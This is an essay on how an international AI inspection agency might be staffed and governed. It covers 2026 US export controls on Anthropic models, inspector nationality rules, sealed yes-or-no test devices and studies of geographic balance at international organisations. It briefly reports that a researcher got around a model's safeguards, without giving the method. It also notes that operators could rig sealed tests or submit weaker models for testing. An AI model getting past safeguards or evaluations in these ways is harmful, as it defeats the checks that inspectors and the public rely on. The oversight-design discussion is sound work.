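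On 12 June 2026 the department abruptly changed its position and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

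The order followed the kind of discovery that an agency's evaluators would make. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the company's chief executive told the government. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. An international evaluator who reported the same discovery might have lost access to the model as a result.

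The legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating a model as a controlled item and treating remote use as an export are both new. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreigners worldwide. Letters of this kind usually restrict dealings with particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

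The department backed down within three weeks. On 26 June it allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It ended the order for both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). This didn't settle whether the government may impose such an order again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries.

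An intergovernmental agency would have no general exemption. The University of Pittsburgh's guidance counts international organisations as foreign persons. The exceptions in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* were narrow as of June 2026. The IAEA may receive goods and software for its safeguards work. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have wider permission, covering technology they see or are told about at an inspected site, and knowledge they gain in the United States and use on inspections abroad. The UN does not qualify for a further exception for friendly governments, because some of its members are not on the American list of such governments.

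An AI agency would need legal permission like that given to chemical weapons inspectors, in the United States and in every other country it inspected. Even the chemical weapons inspectors' permission does not cover samples collected in the United States. For AI, the equivalent of a sample might be a copy of a data centre's logs, which the inspectors would then have to analyse on site.

Friendly governments have had trouble with access too. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul in July, asked Washington to share information earlier before it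 imposed such restrictions again. An agency with Chinese and Russian staff could expect less favourable treatment than Britain's or South Korea's institute.

### Five inspectors and two data centres

Suppose the 300-post agency sends five people to a data centre in the United States to check whether its operator has concealed a large training run. The team includes an electrical engineer, a chip auditor and a records analyst. The agency has many people who can do these three jobs, so it can replace anyone the host refuses. The other two members must have enough frontier experience to recognise such a run, and only ten of the agency's inspectors do. Assume that two of the ten are American, two are Chinese, and one each comes from Britain, Canada, France, India, Singapore and South Korea. The agency later sends a similar team to a data centre in China.

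If everyone were eligible, the ten specialists could form 45 different pairs. The agency needs a good choice of pairs because some people will be ill, on leave or inspecting another site. Suppose also that it never sends inspectors to their own country. It might then work under any of three rules:

- **Both parties excluded.** Nationals of the inspected country and the accusing country stay away, as under the chemical weapons and test ban treaties. Here China has accused the United States, and later the United States accuses China.
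- **Host's refusal.** The host may refuse anyone, as under the IAEA's standard agreement. The United States refuses Chinese inspectors. China refuses Americans and nationals of America's military allies.
- **Host's clearance.** Only people whom the host government has cleared may enter, much as with nuclear weapon designs. The United States clears the British and Canadian inspectors, and China clears no foreigners.

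| Rule | Specialists left for the US site | Possible pairs | Specialists left for the Chinese site | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties excluded | 6 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Host's refusal | 6 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Host's clearance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of pairs falls much faster than the number of people. Losing four of the ten specialists removes two-thirds of the pairs, and losing eight leaves only one pair. Under the refusal rule, the agency could inspect the Chinese site only by sending its Indian and Singaporean specialists together. If China also refused the Indian specialist, perhaps because of a border dispute, the agency could not inspect the site.

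The refusals are guesses, and either government might refuse fewer inspectors or more. Under the clearance rule, the agency could also drop its ban on specialists inspecting their own country, but then the only people judging the Chinese site would be two Chinese specialists cleared by Beijing, and few people in Washington would believe their findings.

The example also shows a practical reason for the agency to recruit from more countries. Under the refusal rule, hiring two more British specialists would add nothing at the Chinese site. Hiring a Brazilian and a Malaysian instead would raise the number of possible pairs from one to six, provided that China accepted them. But few such specialists come from countries that rival powers would all accept, so the agency would do well to train its future specialists in countries on reasonable terms with both Washington and Beijing.

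The treaty could also limit refusals. States might have to object to an inspector when that person joins the list, and lose the right to object once they have notice of an inspection, as the rules for chemical weapons inspectors already provide. The founders could also require each state to accept at least six frontier specialists from at least four countries. A government could still refuse an individual it suspected of spying, but it couldn't refuse everyone on the list.

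### Tests that reveal only a result

A government has less reason to refuse an inspector who will learn very little. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this idea from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA was to confirm that the two countries were removing material from their weapons programmes, but measurements of the material could have revealed how the weapons were designed. Engineers therefore built "information barriers", which let a machine take the measurement and show inspectors only whether the material passed.

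The three parties declared the project a success but never used it. According to Kelley, Russia and the United States might have tolerated the loopholes between themselves, but they judged it too risky to let inspectors from states without nuclear weapons near the equipment. The barriers were meant to let such inspectors take part, but they did not overcome the concern about nationality.

An AI agency could try something similar with lower stakes. Its evaluators could write a test, and the company could run it on its own computers inside a sealed system that reported only whether the model had passed. At a data centre, a sealed meter could report whether the machines had done more computing than the operator declared. Neither check would require anyone to take weights or logs out of the building.

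The agency and the operator would both have to trust the device. The agency would worry that the operator had rigged it or had tested a weaker model than the one the operator actually uses, while the operator would worry that the device was secretly copying data. Both would want to take it apart, so a fair procedure might let them randomly choose one of several identical devices to use and another to dismantle.

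Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if inspectors can ask repeatedly. If they can ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing, and choose the amount each time, each answer lets them halve the range of possible values. Ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the thresholds in advance or limit the number of questions.

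If such devices worked, the agency could send five engineers and auditors to the Chinese site and keep its frontier specialists at headquarters, where China would have no right to refuse them. The specialists would design the test and check the device before the trip. But a sealed test covers only what its designers thought to check, and an evaluator who talks to a model for a week may notice a danger that nobody had listed. The agency would still need people with direct access to the model for that work, and governments would still want to know their nationalities.

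## Testing whether geographical balance improves trust and performance

Governments care about the nationality of an agency's staff, but that doesn't prove that a balanced staff earns more trust or does better work. Researchers have studied both questions at the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Staff there mostly write reports, supervise projects and negotiate loans, so even the strongest findings may not hold for people who evaluate frontier AI.

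### Who gets the posts

Between 1997 and 2015, UN staff came to mirror the world's population more closely, mainly at the expense of powerful states. Parizek and Stephen, in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, tracked countries' shares of staff at 35 UN bodies over that period. They tested three explanations for who gets the posts: powerful states want control, organisations need capable staff, and organisations want to look legitimate. The need for capable staff mattered throughout, while state power came to matter less and representation more, especially in large organisations that attract a lot of attention. An AI agency would be small but very visible, so it could expect similar pressure. The study does not show whether the change in staffing increased trust in the UN.

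The largest emerging powers gained little at the UN. Parízek and Stephen report in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations* that China held about 1.8 per cent of professional posts throughout the period, while India's share rose only from 2.1 to 2.7 per cent. At the IMF, by contrast, the combined staff share of Brazil, Russia, India and China rose from 10 to 14 per cent between 2004 and 2015. Parízek and Stephen argue that countries short of posts have a reason to found their own organisations. China's role in the new Shanghai-based AI organisation fits that argument, though China had other reasons too.

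The distribution of the UN's top posts changed much less. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41 per cent of the Secretariat's 80 or so most senior posts in 1965 and 45 per cent in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The American share shrank, but other rich democracies gained most of what it lost. The most reliable predictor of a country's share was its number of embassies. Each extra percentage point of the world's embassies was associated with another 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of the senior posts. This correlation may not be causal, since a government that takes diplomacy seriously may both open embassies and lobby for posts. Still, if an AI agency balanced only its total staff, the countries with the best diplomats could easily end up with its top jobs.

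The supply of candidates also matters. *Staff recruitment and geographical representation in international organizations* (Eckhard and Steinebach, 2021) compared the staff of 34 organisations with the candidates available in 174 member states. Countries with many people who had relevant work and regional experience were significantly better represented, but countries with many well-educated people were not. This pattern can help developing countries at organisations that work there. At an AI agency, relevant experience would often mean having worked on frontier models, which would favour the United States and China. If the same pattern held, scholarships would do less to broaden the pool of candidates than paid placements in laboratories that test such models.

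### Country knowledge and technical skill

The World Bank offers some of the best evidence on performance, because researchers can compare each project's results with the background of its named leader. Heinzel (2022), in *International bureaucrats and organizational performance*, assembled data on these leaders' nationality, education and length of service. Leaders' knowledge of the country seemed to improve projects on average, while their knowledge of the sector did not. Some evidence suggested that leaders with both did better still.

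This result gives only limited support to geographical balance. Foreigners can also acquire country knowledge by staying in one place, which is why Heinzel recommends moving staff between countries less often. World Bank leaders may also all have enough sector knowledge that a little more makes no difference, which an AI agency couldn't assume of its recruits. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends mainly on the tester's skill, unlike a road project in Tanzania, which depends on Tanzanian ministries and contractors.

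At the World Bank, Heinzel and Liese (2021) linked the supervisory ability and country experience of staff to how well borrowers carried out their projects, but only in investment projects. An AI agency's work advising a health ministry is probably more like those projects than its work evaluating a frontier model.

People with local knowledge also need the authority to act on it. In *Information, power, and location*, Honig (2020) found that simply placing World Bank staff in developing countries had little effect on whether projects succeeded. In the most fragile states, however, the presence of a country director was associated with more success after a reform gave directors more power. World Bank evaluators have reported that the Bank often values knowledge from field staff less than knowledge from headquarters. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it hired advisers from thirty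 countries but let a few people at headquarters decide which risks to test for.

A government might fear that an official who works with her own country will favour it. *Divided loyalties?* (Heinzel, 2021) tested for this favouritism using more than 50,000 contracts from 1,729 World Bank projects between 2000 and 2017. The borrowing country awards the contracts, and the Bank's project leader checks that it has followed the rules. Heinzel compared the same leaders working at home and abroad. Local firms won about 80 per cent of all contracts, and their chance of winning was 18.8 to 21.5 percentage points higher when the leader was at home. The difference fell to 6 points after Heinzel controlled for conditions in each country in each year.

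If the leaders had been helping friends, they would probably have allowed more contracts without open competition. Such contracts were 7 to 8 points less common when the leader worked in their home country, or about equally common in the strictest comparison. Heinzel concludes that the leaders used their local knowledge to find good suppliers. That is reasonable, but a lack of open competition is only a warning sign of corruption, and a leader could also favour a local firm in an open competition. The stakes were also far lower than in an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre, so the study is only weak evidence for letting inspectors examine sites in their own country.

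Peacekeeping missions seem a closer parallel to an inspection team, because people of many nationalities work together under pressure in one country. *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations* (Badache, 2022) summarises Steffen Eckhard's research on the local staff of these missions, who gather information about the area, explain the mission to residents, moderate their colleagues' behaviour and make the mission easier to approach. This research explains how a mixed team could help, but it doesn't measure how much, because it doesn't compare missions of many nationalities with missions of few. Heinzel adds that work on local staff in peacekeeping rests on a small number of cases, and cites a survey in which UN workers considered expatriates more impartial than colleagues serving in their own countries.

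When countries joined the European Union, the European Commission held recruitment competitions open only to their citizens. In a study cited by Badache, Christensen and colleagues examined competitions from 1958 to 2015 and found that the restricted ones put less emphasis on specialist expertise. They didn't show that the recruits did worse work. Setting every candidate the same technical test would reduce the risk of an AI agency giving expertise less weight when it recruits by nationality.

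### What officials and citizens trust

For her article, Badache interviewed 46 diplomats, UN staff and personnel specialists. Diplomats called geographical balance fair and democratic, and thought it gave the UN knowledge it would otherwise lack. UN staff knew this and deliberately took mixed teams to meetings with governments. Yet one staff member said the UN's policies on balance had "absolutely no influence on any recruitment process".

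Most of the diplomats did not know how many of their nationals worked at the Secretariat, but they knew the exact number in its two highest ranks. That suggests a government would care more about who leads an AI agency's evaluations than about a few extra junior analysts. Interviews can show what people say they value, but not whether they would accept an unwelcome finding from a geographically balanced staff.

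Few experiments vary the make-up of an organisation's staff. The broadest is in *Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, by Custer, Heinzel and colleagues. In 2024 they surveyed thousands of ministers, officials, journalists, business people and others in 148 low- and middle-income countries and territories. Each respondent compared two imaginary organisations whose features varied and rated their legitimacy. Respondents in both democracies and autocracies strongly preferred organisations that gave their own country more staff and more votes.

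This is good evidence that representation matters to elites, but it concerns their own country's share, not balance across all countries. An agency with 300 posts and 193 member states can't please one government with an extra post without denying that post to another. The experiment also left out high-income countries, whose governments would pay most of the budget. Its organisations were imaginary, so participants never had to decide whether to obey one.

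A survey about real organisations suggests a different conclusion. *Birds of a feather?* (Heinzel, Richter and colleagues, 2020) uses a 2016 survey that asked senior civil servants in more than 100 countries how impartial the IMF and the World Bank were. The researchers tested whether officials were more suspicious if their country had too few staff or votes, was less aligned with the United States, or took a different view of economic policy. They report substantial evidence that economic views mattered, and recommend that the two organisations hire people with more varied ideas. The survey can't prove what caused what, but it suggests that hiring someone from an official's own country may do little to reassure an official who rejects what that person learned abroad.

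Staff members' ideas can also change an organisation's decisions. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, examined more than 15,000 conditions that the IMF attached to its loans between 1980 and 2016. Because the same official often handled several countries during a career, the researchers could separate the official's influence from the country's circumstances. Officials' personal ideologies affected how many conditions the IMF set and what they required. If AI evaluators vary as much, who holds each post matters a great deal, but evaluators' nationalities won't reveal their views.

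Countries may be more likely to accept an agency's advice when it is tailored to them than when the agency's staff share their nationality. Busch, Feil and colleagues (2021), in *Policy recommendations of international bureaucracies*, surveyed national administrations in more than 80 countries about the financial advice they received from 15 organisations. Advice had more influence when the organisation had ties within the country and had done research specific to it. An AI agency could do some of this through local offices and partners, even in countries that none of its staff come from.

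How citizens would respond is largely unknown. Badache cites research in which black citizens considered the police more legitimate when the force had more black officers. That finding may not apply to AI evaluators, because hardly anyone would meet one in the way people meet police officers. Gravier, whom Badache also discusses, thinks that a representative staff can improve an organisation's standing with governments but probably not with citizens.

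### Excluded states, slow work and missing laboratories

Supporters of geographical balance argue that states will not accept rules from an agency that excludes them. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, points out that AI capabilities spread, so countries that matter little today may matter later. A single country that failed to stop the release of software useful for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Her examples of failure are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Major economies led both, and both seem to have faltered partly because other countries distrusted them. The complaint in each case was about who negotiated the rules, so these examples support giving countries a vote more than they support giving them posts in a secretariat.

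Supporters also argue that local knowledge reveals harms that others miss. Tanzania wanted to use AI to decide which roads to repair, but the available algorithms were trained on smooth American and European roads, and more than 95 per cent of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt roads. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) report in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the government and a group of scientists solved the problem by labelling pictures of local roads and training a new algorithm. A Tanzanian evaluator might have noticed the weakness sooner, but fixing it took local data, which nobody needed an international post to collect.

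Anthony and colleagues give a better reason for making the staff itself diverse. The designers of a tuberculosis test must decide whether it is worse to miss a sick patient or to alarm a healthy one, and the answer depends partly on their values. Evaluators make a similar choice when they set the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Nationality is a poor guide to anyone's values, but a team that sets thresholds for the whole world should at least include people who know what harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do in a poor country.

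Critics reply that slow or weak technical work also destroys legitimacy. If evaluators certify a model as safe and it then helps someone attack a hospital, few governments will be reassured because the evaluators came from twelve countries. A correct report that arrives six months after the model's release is not much better. Adan accepts that smaller, more similar groups can agree faster. UNMOVIC combined staff from many countries with accurate inspections in Iraq, but it had almost three years to prepare.

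Existing research doesn't settle which failing does more harm. According to the studies Badache reviews, citizens' confidence in international organisations depends heavily on whether they think the organisations can solve problems. But when governments criticised the UN Security Council, they complained more about its procedures than its results. An AI agency would need the confidence of both citizens and governments. Critics of quotas have a stronger case when the posts are for evaluators, because a missed danger can hurt people who have never heard of the agency. Their case is weaker for lawyers and policy advisers, who are easier to find.

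In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former IAEA expert argues that international posts reward talented people for leaving but do little for the universities they left. At the IAEA, the expert saw senior officials from developing countries take part in decisions, while many of those countries lacked the scientists and institutions to make full use of nuclear technology. The expert sees the same pattern on the UN's AI panel, many of whose members studied or work in Europe and North America.

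The expert offers personal experience rather than data, but the shortages in developing countries are real. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries had access to the internet in 2024, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Many universities in developing countries also lack the computers and specialised teachers needed for an advanced AI course. A ministry in such a country may receive an excellent report from the agency and have nobody who can check it or put it into practice.

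Posts at the agency still have value, because officials can bring skills and contacts home, as the IAEA's traineeship intends, and some knowledge of unreleased models will be available only to people inside the agency. But the expert is right that appointing an official doesn't build a laboratory in the official's home country, and an agency shouldn't count appointments as additions to that country's research capacity.

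### Votes, money and shared research

Geographic quotas for posts take almost no money away from laboratories in underrepresented countries. The agency has to pay an evaluator whatever her nationality, so choosing a Ghanaian over a Korean doesn't change how much money could go to a university in Accra. But posts and laboratories do compete for attention in negotiations, because a government with little bargaining power has to decide whether to use it to get a post, a vote or a research fund.

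Votes have an advantage because all 193 members can have one at the same time. As Custer and colleagues explain, most UN bodies give each country one vote, while the IMF and the World Bank give more votes to members that contribute more capital. Equal votes on which risks to test for, and what score counts as dangerous, would give Kenya more influence over the agency than one or two Kenyan analysts could. But equal votes don't remove the advantages of power. *Mediating power?* (Heinzel 2022), a study of 69 organisations between 1970 and 2017, found that powerful countries were better able to secure the top job where members chose the head by majority vote. A delegation that can't follow a technical report may also vote as a larger country advises.

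The elites in the 2024 experiment valued other things that an agency can offer every member at once. They preferred organisations that had to investigate complaints about rights violations, consult the people affected and publish information about their work. The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel for complaints in 1994, and other development banks copied it. An AI agency could let any government or affected group request a review of an evaluation. For a country with no nationals on the staff, that right might be worth more than a promise of future posts.

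Money helps most when countries pool it. If each of the agency's 300 posts cost $250,000 a year, and members added 5 per cent of that total for research in developing countries, the fund would be worth $3.75 million. Split among 130 countries, it would give each about $29,000, which might not pay for one researcher. Five regional laboratories would each get $750,000, enough for ten researchers at $50,000 and $250,000 worth of computing. The laboratories could test existing models in local languages, but their budgets would be far too small to train a frontier model.

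Some countries have started to pool resources. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative to build models in African languages and sell services in local currencies. At the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested that willing countries agree by 2027 on a minimum set of common practices, which could include shared terms, compatible incident reports and ways of evaluating models in several languages. A laboratory in Nairobi that used the same methods as the agency could report that a safeguard failed in Swahili, and the agency could check the result without starting again.

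Chatham House acknowledges that such cooperation can't overcome the technological dominance of the United States and China. A regional laboratory couldn't force a company to hand over an unreleased model, and it would need steady long-term funding. Even so, most countries in the Global South would probably gain more from equal votes and a good regional laboratory than from a few scattered junior posts. They should still press for some senior posts in evaluation and threshold-setting, where one person can influence what the agency looks for.

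### What an overseer could track

An overseer, such as a committee of member states or an independent auditor, would need figures that managers can't easily improve without improving the agency. Weaver, Heinzel and colleagues (2022) studied staff at the IMF and the World Bank and recommended detailed workforce figures and yearly progress reports with a response from management. Five measures would cover most of what an AI agency needs to know.

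| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by grade | Each nationality's share of every grade and team, including consultants and donor-funded staff | Titles may not show who really decides |
| Residence and passport | Every passport held, and where the person worked in the five years before joining | Recent residence misses earlier experience |
| Time to fill vacancies | Median days from advertisement to arrival, with the reason for any delay | Managers can save time by choosing weak candidates |
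| Acceptance of findings | Share of unfavourable findings that the government concerned acts on | Mild findings are easier to accept |
| Error rate | Share of known dangers that evaluators miss, and of safe models that they wrongly flag | A few tests reveal very little |

The choice of baseline can change whether staffing looks geographically balanced. Badache (2016), in *The UN Secretariat*, found that developing countries had more than their share of UN staff overall but too few of the upper-level posts, and that the results changed when she compared staff with budget contributions instead of population. The overseer should therefore choose the baseline before seeing the results and keep it for several years.

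Acceptance of findings is the hardest measure to interpret. A government that accepts praise for its companies doesn't thereby show that it trusts the evaluators, so only responses to unfavourable findings should count. Silence should be recorded separately, because a ministry may disagree or may simply lack the staff to respond. The overseer could compare governments that have nationals on the evaluation team with those that don't, but the two groups would also differ in wealth and in how many AI companies they host. Acceptance could also rise because evaluators had begun to avoid offending anyone, so a rising rate is better evidence of trust if the error rate is steady or falling.

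The overseer could measure errors by building dangers into some models, mixing these with safe ones, and counting the mistakes evaluators make. One bad year would prove little about a team or its recruitment, because a team that missed 4 dangers out of 40 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent.

The same tests could supply evidence missing from the research on international organisations. The agency could assign equally qualified evaluators at random to teams with few or many nationalities, and compare how many of the planted dangers each kind of team found. It would need about 200 planted dangers for each kind of team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between missing 10 per cent and missing 20 per cent. At 40 a year for each, that would take five years, and probably longer because the same people would take many of the tests.
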